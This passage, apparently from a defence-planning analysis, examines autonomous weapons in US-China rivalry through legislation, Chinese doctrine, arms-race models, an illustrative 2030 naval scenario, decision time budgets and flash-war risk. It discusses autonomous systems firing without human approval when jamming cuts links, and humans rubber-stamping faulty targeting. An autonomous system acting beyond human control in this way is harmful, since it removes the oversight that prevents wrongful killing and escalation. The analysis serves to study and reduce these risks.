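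A legal requirement to keep records would be useful if, for example, an American vessel fired on a Chinese patrol boat by mistake. Washington would need to find out quickly what the vessel had detected, and might want to show Beijing. The testing rules look weaker. They would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

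The draft would also put the existing review into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) explains that this could effectively override the president's order for a rapid revision, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The article overstates the draft by suggesting that it would keep people in the "kill chain" for every attack. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the narrower wording, a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the directive's own vague phrase.

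The House draft had no comparable rules on human control of weapons, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. It did include a provision on decision-support systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the provision would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force. The two approaches would complement each other well, since human approval is a weak safeguard when the person relies on recommendations from bad software.

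By 8 December neither house had passed a final bill. That day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text in an announcement that did not mention autonomous weapons. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), includes a section titled "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". The title alone does not show that the section concerns weapons, because a vessel also needs autonomy to avoid collisions. Planners should treat the Senate committee's rules as proposals until they appear in a signed law.

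### Chinese weapons

The firmest evidence that China has autonomous weapons is decades old. China bought the radar-hunting Harpy from Israel in the 1990s and later displayed a similar weapon of its own. Its warships also carry close-in guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Under the Pentagon's definition, both countries fielded autonomous weapons long before the current build-up.

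The evidence for China's newer systems comes mostly from parades, air shows and state media. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the army showed very large uncrewed submarines, uncrewed combat aircraft, a drone boat and four-legged robots. In November the air force released film of its GJ-11 stealth drone flying with crewed fighters, and the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with a catapult that can launch drones, began sea trials. The Jiutian, a 16-tonne aircraft meant to carry smaller drones, made its first flight in December. In January 2026 state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones, and claimed the drones could keep working together under jamming.

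The most relevant weapon for an encounter at sea is probably the Orca, an uncrewed warship of about 500 tonnes that China exhibited at the 2024 Zhuhai air show. Its existence makes the scenario's Chinese fleet believable, but doesn't establish how many such ships China will have in 2030 or what they may do without orders.

Public displays prove that a weapon exists, and sometimes that it moves. At a Soviet air show in 1955, the air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once, and American estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet turned out to be far too high. Software is even easier to exaggerate. A film of 200 drones flying in formation cannot show whether they chose their own targets, followed a rehearsed programme or had operators outside the frame.

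China publishes no figure for its spending on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can only guess at it. Its official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan. In its 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon estimated China's true military spending that year at $330 billion to $450 billion, or 40% to 90% above the official figure. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate isn't comparable with the American request for $74 billion, because it is six years older, leaves out secret contracts and covers AI, while the American figure mostly covers drones.

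### Chinese doctrine and rules

Chinese strategists expect the "informatized" warfare of networks and precision missiles to be followed by "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes everything from reconnaissance to command and attack. The government's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The Pentagon's annual reports also describe a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which involves using data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's military system quickly, then striking them with forces from several services.

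In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This judgment concerns the army's preparations and does not mean that China has decided to attack. It is also weak evidence about whether Chinese drones will choose their own targets. A doctrine that values speed gives the army a reason to let machines make decisions, but the party insists on tight political control of the army, which is a reason not to.

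China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The nearest thing is a paper that it gave to the United Nations talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention or control for the whole of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills or injures indiscriminately;
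- it can learn from its surroundings and expand its own abilities in ways people did not expect.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war.

If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon would qualify, because hardly any army would want one it could not aim or stop. China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it plans to build. On a more generous reading, the paper sets a standard for all other weapons, since requiring that they can be suspended "at any time" is stricter than anything in the American directive.

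There is a gap between these categories in the worked case. A Chinese vessel is acceptable while its operators can call off an attack. Once jamming cuts their link to it, they cannot, so the vessel no longer meets the standard. But it is not clearly unacceptable, because it does not learn new abilities and may be able to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat. American diplomats should ask their Chinese counterparts which category it falls into, and the Chinese could reasonably ask whether the American exemption for supervised weapons has the same gap.

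### Chinese worries about losing control

The June memorandum claims that America's competitors employ military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but some Chinese military writers do worry about oversight. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Georgetown centre, examines 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. Their authors complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and doubted that commanders could trust the resulting systems. Some feared that AI would make crises harder to control.

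These worries have also appeared in public. In July 2025 three writers warned in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and called for legal and ethical research. In March 2026, after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, a spokesman for China's defence ministry warned against giving algorithms power over life and death, and compared the possible result to the film *The Terminator*.

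The journal articles are better evidence than the spokesman's remarks. Specialists who write for colleagues about bad data and weak testing have little to gain from making their own army look unprepared, although some may want a bigger research budget. The spokesman was criticizing a rival and gave no account of China's own rules. The evidence counts against a scenario in which every Chinese officer is indifferent to losing control, and it suggests that some people in Beijing who read an American proposal on safeguards would already see the problem. It does not show that a Chinese admiral would hold back a weapon that engineers considered unreliable.

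### Handling unequal evidence

Xinhua reported the American budget request within hours of Hegseth's speech. American analysts get no comparable information from China, and they may fill the gaps by wrongly assuming that China will do whatever the United States would do, or that it already has everything its strategists have described. American openness also makes American programmes look worse because their delays and failed tests become public, but the lack of reported Chinese failures is not evidence that Chinese systems work.

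US intelligence agencies guard against some of these errors by separating likelihood from confidence. Under their analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst might write that by 2030 some Chinese vessels will likely be able to return fire without an order, and add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low. A commander then knows that one good piece of intelligence could change the estimate.

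Applied to the worked case, the method gives something like this. The confidence levels are judgments that another analyst could dispute.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 | Confidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ships have guns that can fire at incoming threats without an order for each shot | Fielded | High | Performance against uncrewed boats |
| The United States will have thousands more uncrewed systems by 2030 | Partly fielded, partly funded | High | The share that can choose targets |
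| The Autonomous Warfare Command will be working by October 2027 | Announced | Low | A law and a budget |
| China has munitions that search for radars and attack them | Fielded | High | Numbers and rules for use |
| China will have armed uncrewed warships at sea by 2030 | Announced | Moderate | Numbers in service |
| Chinese vessels will be allowed to return fire after losing contact | Inferred | Low | Orders, software and tests |

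Weak evidence should move an estimate only a little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China has software that lets a swarm keep fighting under jamming, and then sees the television report about the 200 drones. The analyst puts the chance that state television would broadcast such a report at 60% if China has the software and still 40% if it doesn't, because the broadcaster likes to impress. The new estimate is (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 60%. Ten more broadcasts from the same source would not justify ten more increases, because the broadcaster has the same motive for airing all of them.

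For quantities, a range is more honest than a single figure. The scenario has 60 Chinese vessels. Suppose that between 10% and 80% of them can return fire without contact, which is 6 to 48 vessels, and that jamming cuts off a third of each group. Between 2 and 16 vessels could then fire with nobody able to stop them. The range is wide, but the first shot needs only one vessel, so even the low end keeps the scenario alive. The high end matters more for what happens next, because 16 vessels can do far more damage than 2 before anyone restores contact. (These figures are illustrative, like all the others in the worked case.)

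The analyst also keeps a list of unknowns, and ranks them by whether the answer would change the American rules for 2028. China's exact number of drone boats would rank fairly low. These would rank near the top:

- What may a Chinese vessel do after it loses contact, and which officer can give it permission to fire? Intercepted orders or observed exercises would help, as would a direct answer from Beijing.
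- Which American weapons have passed senior review? The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about this, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Indo-Pacific Command's staff can ask, but Chinese analysts have to guess.
- Which American rules will apply in 2030? The answer depends on the directive's annual reviews and on what Congress puts into law.
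- How often does each side's software mistake one kind of vessel for another at night and under jamming? The United States can test its own, and should do so before it estimates China's.

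## Tracing how rivalry could become an arms race

The worked case begins with the weapons of late 2026 and ends with 100 uncrewed vessels facing each other east of Taiwan in October 2030. To explain the four years in between, the analyst has to find the forces that could lead both countries to build faster and check less, and then decide which combinations are believable.

### Five driving forces

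Fear of being second is the easiest force to document. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what people want). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders fear falling behind in AI more than they did with earlier weapons, because they think the loser may never catch up. Few leaders today would feel safe with 59% of a rival's AI capability, although Germany launched only 59% as many large warships as Britain between 1908 and 1912 (17 to 29) and could still fight the British navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916.

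Cheap mass production makes it possible to act on the fear. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an army flying 10,000 drones by remote control needs about 10,000 operators. If software flies the drones, he said, one person can launch a hundred of them, and copying the software costs almost nothing.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both armies a reason to let the drone finish an attack by itself. But that war is fought mostly on land and over short distances, so planners can learn little from it about how uncrewed ships would behave in the Pacific.

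Secrecy leaves each side guessing how autonomous the other's weapons are. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) says that public information on current weapons is often vague about how much the machine decides, and that some weapons may be more autonomous in practice than their makers admit.

Testing is weak partly because the technology is new. In 2019 a RAND assessment for Congress found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and worked properly. Scharre worries that China's army may take even more risks, because it feels behind or because Xi has ordered a weapon into service and nobody wants to report that it fails.

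### Combining the forces into futures

Five forces can combine in too many ways for analysts to write a scenario for each combination, so they usually pick the two forces that are both most important and most uncertain. They make these the axes of a grid and treat each corner as a possible future. For the worked case, the axes might be how strongly each country reacts to the other's build-up and how thoroughly it tests its weapons.

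| | Full testing | Shortened testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak reaction** | Slow, careful adoption | Careless adoption |
| **Strong reaction** | A race in numbers | A race in shortcuts |

A commander can understand this grid in a minute, but it leaves out three of the five forces. It also works poorly if the axes are linked. A country that feels hurried is more likely to skip tests, so the analyst should check that a country could plausibly end up in each corner. The F-35 fighter is a precedent for "careless adoption", which looks the least natural of the four. The programme took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon started production before the first test flight.

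Morphological analysis keeps all the forces. The analyst gives each force several settings, then looks for pairs that could not occur together. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky used the method in the 1940s to list possible kinds of jet engine, and Swedish defence researchers adapted it for scenarios in the 1990s.

| Force | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being second | Each side expects to catch up later | Fear rises after each rival display | Each side thinks a lost lead is permanent |
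| Mass production | Hundreds of weapons | Thousands | Tens of thousands |
| Wartime lessons | Autonomy disappointed its users | Mixed results | Autonomy decided battles |
| Secrecy | Both sides publish their rules | One side does | Neither does |
| Testing | Full | Shortened for urgent orders | Routinely waived |

Five forces with three settings each give 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations, but only 90 pairs of settings to check. For example, armies are unlikely to buy tens of thousands of autonomous weapons after such weapons have disappointed everyone who used them. Ruling out that pair removes 27 combinations.

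The method is slow, and the analyst must still choose a handful of futures from a long list. But it can reveal combinations nobody had thought of, such as mild fear with total secrecy. A sensible compromise is to use the larger table to find the futures and the grid to explain them.

### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up in an arms race even if both only want to be safe. When one arms to protect itself, the other becomes less secure and arms in response, which may leave both worse off. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978.

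Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and that the harm comes from how the rival responds. Scharre (2021) recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from the weapons, and neither side gained much.

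Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could distinguish weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Uncrewed vessels are hard to classify in this way. The same hull can escort merchant ships to Taiwan or lie in wait outside a Chinese naval base, and switching between the two missions might take only a change of software.

The security dilemma may not fit Taiwan, because it assumes that both sides mainly want security, and China says it will take the island by force if necessary. If Beijing is waiting for a chance to invade, American restraint meant to prevent a war could encourage one. The worked case avoids this problem by assuming that neither government wants a war, an assumption a planner would have to drop when applying its lessons to an invasion scenario.

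### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, put this kind of spiral into mathematics. Let *x* be the size of one country's forces and *y* the size of the other's. Their rates of change over time are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The reaction term *k* measures how strongly a country responds to its rival's forces, and *a* measures how much the cost of its own forces discourages it from adding more. The term *g* represents grievance, the ambitions or resentments that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. Richardson let these values differ between the two countries, but the model is easier to follow when they are the same.

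Suppose *a* is 0.4 and *g* is 10. If *k* is 0.3, both forces settle at 100. At that size, the rival's forces add 0.3 × 100 = 30 a year and grievance adds 10, while cost takes away 0.4 × 100 = 40, so nothing changes. If *k* is 0.5, the forces never settle, because the rival's forces add more than cost takes away however large the two forces become. The table starts both countries at 50.

| Years from the start | Each side's forces, k = 0.3 | Each side's forces, k = 0.5 |
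|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 66 | 124 |
| 10 | 82 | 308 |
| 20 | 93 | 1,008 |

The outcome depends on whether *k* is larger or smaller than *a*. Grievance affects where the forces settle but cannot start a runaway race by itself. A moderate change in how strongly two countries react to each other can therefore matter more to a planner than how much they dislike each other.

Richardson tested the idea on the military spending of two European alliances between 1909 and 1913. When he plotted each year's increase in their combined spending against the total, the four points lay almost on a straight line, as his equations predict. But four points are not much evidence, and the equations fit many other rivalries badly.

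Richardson's equations also ignore that real countries run out of money, change governments and sometimes negotiate. Each side in the model sees the other's forces accurately and reacts at once, whereas China and the United States have to guess and then wait years for ships to be built. The model also omits defence companies, which lobby for orders whatever the rival does. It uses a single number for each country's forces, so it cannot distinguish a well-tested fleet from a dangerous one. Richardson said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, which makes them useful for warning about an arms race but poor at predicting one.

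### Numbers, speed and safeguards

Countries can race in at least three ways, and Richardson's model fits only a race in numbers. They can also race in speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. Scharre compares this contest to the evolution of predators and prey, in which each becomes faster and neither gains an advantage. A race in speed also leaves people less time to make decisions.

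Countries can also compete by relaxing safeguards, such as by testing less, loosening the rules for firing, or dropping the requirement that a person be able to stop the weapon. Of the three forms of competition, this one matters most for loss of control, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the two fleets have 1,000 close encounters a month, and a well-tested vessel wrongly fires in one encounter out of 100,000, or about once every eight years. If both fleets double in size, each vessel has twice as many others to meet, so encounters might quadruple and a wrongful shot would occur about every two years. If the fleets stay the same size but shortened testing misses a fault that causes one wrongful shot in 1,000 encounters, a wrongful shot would occur about every month.

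The fault might go unnoticed because developers skipped the tests that would have found it. The V-22 Osprey, a troop-carrying aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, is a well-documented example. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000, that same airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people.

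A fast weapon with narrow, tested limits is often safer than a slow one without them, even though a person cannot stop something that happens in milliseconds. A ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching like a missile could start a war in fewer situations than a slow patrol vessel that no longer responds to an order to stop.

Militaries also want reliable weapons, because a faulty one might sink their own ships. This restrains them, but perhaps less than outsiders expect. Scharre notes that accidents accounted for nearly a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020, and that armed forces accept such losses as part of preparing for war. Caution is even harder when a rival is secretive. An admiral who cannot see how well China tests its weapons may assume that it hardly tests them at all, and conclude that the United States can do without its own tests.

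### Is there an arms race?

Scharre says there is no arms race in military AI. He uses a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10%, and may reach 20% or 25%. Scharre compares this standard with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. He later rounded the figure to 1% and told 80,000 Hours that this was not an arms race, or even a priority.

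He calls the contest an adoption competition, meaning that the winner will be whoever learns to use the technology well. If the best American AI is a year ahead of the best Chinese AI, but the American military takes five or ten years to put new AI to use, the one-year lead hardly matters. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) supports this view, using autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon down.

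Others think the race is real. AI Frontiers calls it more intense than earlier arms races, mostly because of what leaders believe is at stake. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* warns that countries competing to be first will give too little attention to safety. Neither argument depends on Wallace's spending test, so the two camps are partly arguing about different things.

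Scharre's budget figure of 0.7% is now old. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, about 3.6% of a total request of $1.5 trillion (DefenseScoop, 2026). The two percentages are not comparable, because the newer one includes drones that people fly and leaves out AI used elsewhere. Some of the money is also for existing work. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers all uncrewed programmes together for the first time.

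The total request would easily pass Wallace's test, since Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts it 42% above the current year. But Congress is unlikely to provide it. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, says there is no time left to pass the reconciliation part and expects a final figure closer to $1 trillion. A 42% rise to $1.5 trillion implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion, so Coons's figure would mean no growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its proposal as the largest annual defence investment in American history after inflation, but it amounts to only 3.22% of national income, well below the Cold War average. China's official budget has recently grown by about 7% a year, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below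 his threshold.

"Adoption competition" therefore describes 2026 better than "arms race", although some of the reaction that defines an arms race is already there. The Pentagon justified Replicator as an answer to China's larger numbers. But there is no good evidence that China is buying autonomous weapons in response to American ones rather than because of what it has seen in Ukraine.

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an arms race can create one, because each government treats the other's investments as proof that the race is urgent. Scharre also advises American officials to avoid the phrase, because it gives other countries a motive to cut corners on testing. Two countries could relax their safeguards dangerously even if their spending stayed flat.

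### Threat inflation and the missile gap

Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. The best-known American example is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was far ahead.

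Even after the discovery, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in intercontinental missiles. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, admitted that the American force was larger than the country had planned or needed. He explained that planners had to prepare for the "worst plausible case", and that in 1961 nobody knew how many missiles the Soviet Union would decide to build. He added that each side's plans affected the other's. The air force's desire for even more missiles and Kennedy's promise to be strong on defence also contributed to the build-up.

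In Richardson's equations, exaggerating the rival's forces has the same effect as a larger *k*, because the planner responds to a number larger than *y*. If both countries in the stable example exaggerate each other's forces by two-thirds, *k* effectively rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the race no longer has a limit. An exaggeration of one-third is enough to reach the tipping point.

If American planners alone exaggerate by two-thirds, forces in the model still level off, because the product of the two reaction terms (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15) stays below *a* squared (0.16). But they level off at 900 for the United States and 700 for China, instead of 100 each. Reaching those levels would take many decades, and no real budget would allow it. Still, the example shows that one side's exaggeration can enlarge both forces even if the other side judges its rival accurately.

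Both political systems create incentives to exaggerate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to predict an American surprise attack. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its agents by how much information they supplied, so the agents filled the system with worthless reports. For the United States, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to the national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission, which had many members from the industry, warned about China and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence for the warning, though it does not make the warning wrong.

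Planners have a good reply to this, which is that underestimating an enemy can do far more harm than overestimating one. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test took place in August 1949. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that, after the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile deployments had repeatedly been too low. A navy that discovers such a mistake during a crisis does not have time to build more ships.

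The reply is sound as long as preparing does not change what the rival does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China has a large autonomous fleet, that being unprepared for it would mean a loss of 100 units, and that preparing means a loss of 5 but removes the danger. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, so the United States should prepare. But if its preparations also lead China to loosen its rules, and this adds a 6% chance of an accidental war with a loss of 100, the expected loss from preparing rises to 11 and doing nothing is better. Planners who leave out the rival's response will nearly always conclude that they should build more. They can limit this problem by keeping their best estimate separate from their safety margin, and by using the margin for things that threaten China less, such as spare factory capacity or defences for crewed ships.

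### The path to October 2030

The worked case follows the "race in shortcuts" corner of the grid. In the larger table, fear of being second is set to severe, and the other four forces stay in the middle column. Setting all five to their worst would make the story less likely but no more useful. The numbers are again illustrative.

In 2027 Congress gives the Pentagon much less than the $74 billion it requested for drones. Chinese planners have already prepared a response to the full request. They suspect that secret budgets will make up the difference, so they keep to their plan and order more armed uncrewed ships. By the end of the year, the United States has 10 such ships in the western Pacific and China has 15.

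That winter, Chinese state television shows uncrewed boats that keep firing while their communications are jammed. American analysts judge, with low confidence, that the boats could likely do this in battle. When the judgment reaches planners at Indo-Pacific Command, the briefing slides no longer mention the analysts' low confidence.

In 2028 the command has to settle its rules. Its staff argue that a vessel that cannot defend itself after losing contact is an easy target for the Chinese navy, and ask for permission to let such vessels return fire. Senior officials approve the request as urgent. To meet the deadline, the navy completes only a third of its planned tests under jamming. A congressional hearing makes the new rule public, and China gives its own vessels the same permission. The fleets now number 20 and 30 vessels.

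China's decision to copy the rule is the least certain step in this path, because outsiders know little about Chinese orders. An analyst should also trace a version in which China refuses. American vessels could still fire by mistake, but Chinese vessels that had lost contact would not fire back, and the fighting might end there.

One night in 2029, an American vessel misidentifies a Chinese fisheries patrol boat as an attacker, and its supervisor stops it from firing with a few seconds to spare. The navy classifies the report and corrects the fault it found, but it does not repeat the tests it had skipped, and nobody tells Beijing. Two months later, a Chinese vessel has a similar near miss, which China also keeps secret. By the end of the year, there are 30 American vessels and 45 Chinese ones.

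When China's coast guard starts inspecting ships bound for Taiwan in the summer of 2030, the president wants to respond without putting sailors at risk, so Washington sends the uncrewed vessels to watch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that replacing people with machines makes it politically easier for leaders to start or escalate a conflict. Beijing sends its own uncrewed vessels to watch the American ones. By October the fleets number 40 and 60, often within sight of each other.

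## Working out how much time people have to decide

In the worked case, supervisors on both sides can in principle stop any attack by the 100 vessels, but whether they can in practice depends on how many seconds pass between the first sign of a threat and the last moment when a response would still work. Analysts estimate how much of that time is left for thought with a time budget, which subtracts the time each necessary step takes.

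### The time budget

The time budget covers five steps. Sensors *detect* an object, and software or a person *classifies* it by working out what it is and what it seems to be doing. Someone *reports* it to a person with the authority to act. That person *approves* or refuses an attack, perhaps after consulting a lawyer or a senior commander. The last step is the *action*, which includes the time a shot takes to reach its target.

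Suppose a Chinese uncrewed boat turns towards an American vessel and will be close enough to damage it in four minutes. The table gives illustrative times in seconds.

| | Links working | Links jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 240 | 240 |
| Detection | 20 | 40 |
| Classification | 50 | 80 |
| Reporting | 20 | 60 |
| Legal and command approval | 90 | 90 |
| Action | 30 | 30 |
| Time left over | 30 | −60 |

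When the links work, the supervisor has half a minute to spare, enough to ask one more question. Under partial jamming, the steps take a minute longer than the time available, so the vessel either fires without approval or fails to fire in time.

Analysts also work out how long people have to recall a weapon after launch. Nobody can recall a shell, but some missiles and drones can turn away if an order reaches them. Defense One (2015) noted that a software "kill switch" works only while the communications link holds and the weapon still responds to commands. Jamming can therefore eliminate the time people have to recall a weapon, as well as the time they have to approve its use.

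In practice, the time available can be much shorter. In early 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen were firing ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the American naval commander in the region, told CBS that a missile took about 75 seconds to arrive, which left a destroyer's captain 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down, according to The Palestine Chronicle. The other steps presumably took up the remaining minute.

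### Two hundred objects in a minute

In a large attack, one person may also have to make many decisions at once. Suppose 200 drones, boats and decoys arrive within 60 seconds, and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve or reject an attack on each one. The operator can judge only 12 of them, or 6%, in that minute. Judging all 200 would take one person nearly 17 minutes, or 17 people one minute if they divided the work perfectly.

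The operator could approve attacks in groups. If software sorts the objects into 10 groups of 20, the operator can deal with all of them in 50 seconds. But the operator is then judging each group as a whole, so if the software has put a fishing boat in a group with 19 attack boats, the operator will approve an attack on the fishing boat without looking at it.

Commanders could instead delegate, deciding in advance what the system may attack while an operator watches and can stop it. With more than three objects arriving every second, an operator who takes 10 seconds to notice a mistake and react will stop the system after about 33 attacks.

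The remaining option is to accept losses by firing only at the 12 objects the operator has judged. No captain with 300 sailors aboard would let the other 188 through, but a government might reasonably prefer losing ten uncrewed vessels to sinking one ship by mistake. But an enemy who learns of this policy can easily destroy the fleet, which would be disastrous at the start of an invasion.

The right choice depends on what the objects are likely to be. Delegation makes sense against objects that fly like missiles, because they have nobody aboard and leave no time for a person to decide. Against slow boats that might carry a crew, accepting the loss of an uncrewed vessel is easier to justify. Indo-Pacific Command's staff could write both rules for the same vessel.

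### Control without time to judge

People can have formal power to approve every shot and still have no real influence. In the first of the two Patriot accidents in 2003, the battery could not fire without an operator's approval. Its software misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, the operator accepted the identification, and the battery shot down the jet, killing its crew. Scharre describes the case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He reports that an army investigation criticized the Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

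CNAS points out that after the mistake, the operators quickly regained control and prevented more wrongful shots. A supervisor who has no time to prevent the first error may still have time to prevent later ones, which is a good reason to keep supervisors even where approving each shot has become a formality.

Exercises can measure how well human approval prevents mistaken attacks. If the staff hide 10 harmless objects among 200 proposed targets and the operators approve attacks on 9 of the 10, the approval step is preventing very few mistaken attacks.

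Under the Pentagon's directive, people can exercise their judgment earlier, when they send the weapon out. That works well if they can foresee what the weapon will encounter, but badly in a crisis, when a government wants its forces to be both firm and careful. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that commanders can give people ambiguous guidance, such as to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what it means. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

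### How one side's speed shortens the other's budget

The American vessel in the table has 240 seconds because the Chinese boat needs four minutes to come close. If China builds boats that need only two, the American steps, which take 210 seconds, no longer fit. Dropping the 90 seconds for approval brings them down to 120, which is just enough. But Chinese commanders now face vessels that respond a minute and a half sooner, so they have the same reason to drop their own approval step, after which neither side has a person making the decision.

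*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that a race in speed could leave leaders unable to make decisions as fast as their forces act. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, uses the phrase "arms race in speed" for hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

American officials already use short decision times to argue for autonomy. In March 2026 SecurityWeek reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had imagined having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against something that was attacking. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he has also told Congress the rules on autonomy need updating, partly because of what adversaries might do. His argument is sound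 for a missile in space, but it does not apply to a patrol boat, which may have people aboard and may only be passing.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that time pressure pushes decision-makers towards quick, intuitive judgments instead of deliberate ones. Leaders who fear losing a war before they have time to think may also authorize subordinates in advance to act without them.

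But Horowitz adds that AI could give people more time to consider their response by recognizing a missile launch sooner. In the table, cutting classification from 50 seconds to 5 would raise the spare time from 30 seconds to 75. The commander could use the extra 45 seconds to think or fire 45 seconds earlier. The Lowy Institute says that Maven, the American targeting system, speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without sacrificing analytical judgment. That can be true only if people use some of the time they save to check the results, which will be hard for commanders who expect the enemy to fire as early as possible.

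### Scharre's flash-war argument

Scharre worries about what happens when two fast systems meet. "Flash crashes are bad enough," he wrote in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018); "a flash war would be downright disastrous." Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how its machines will behave against its rival's. In a crisis the machines react to each other's reactions, and the fighting could spread before anyone understands what started it.

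His model is the American stock market on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

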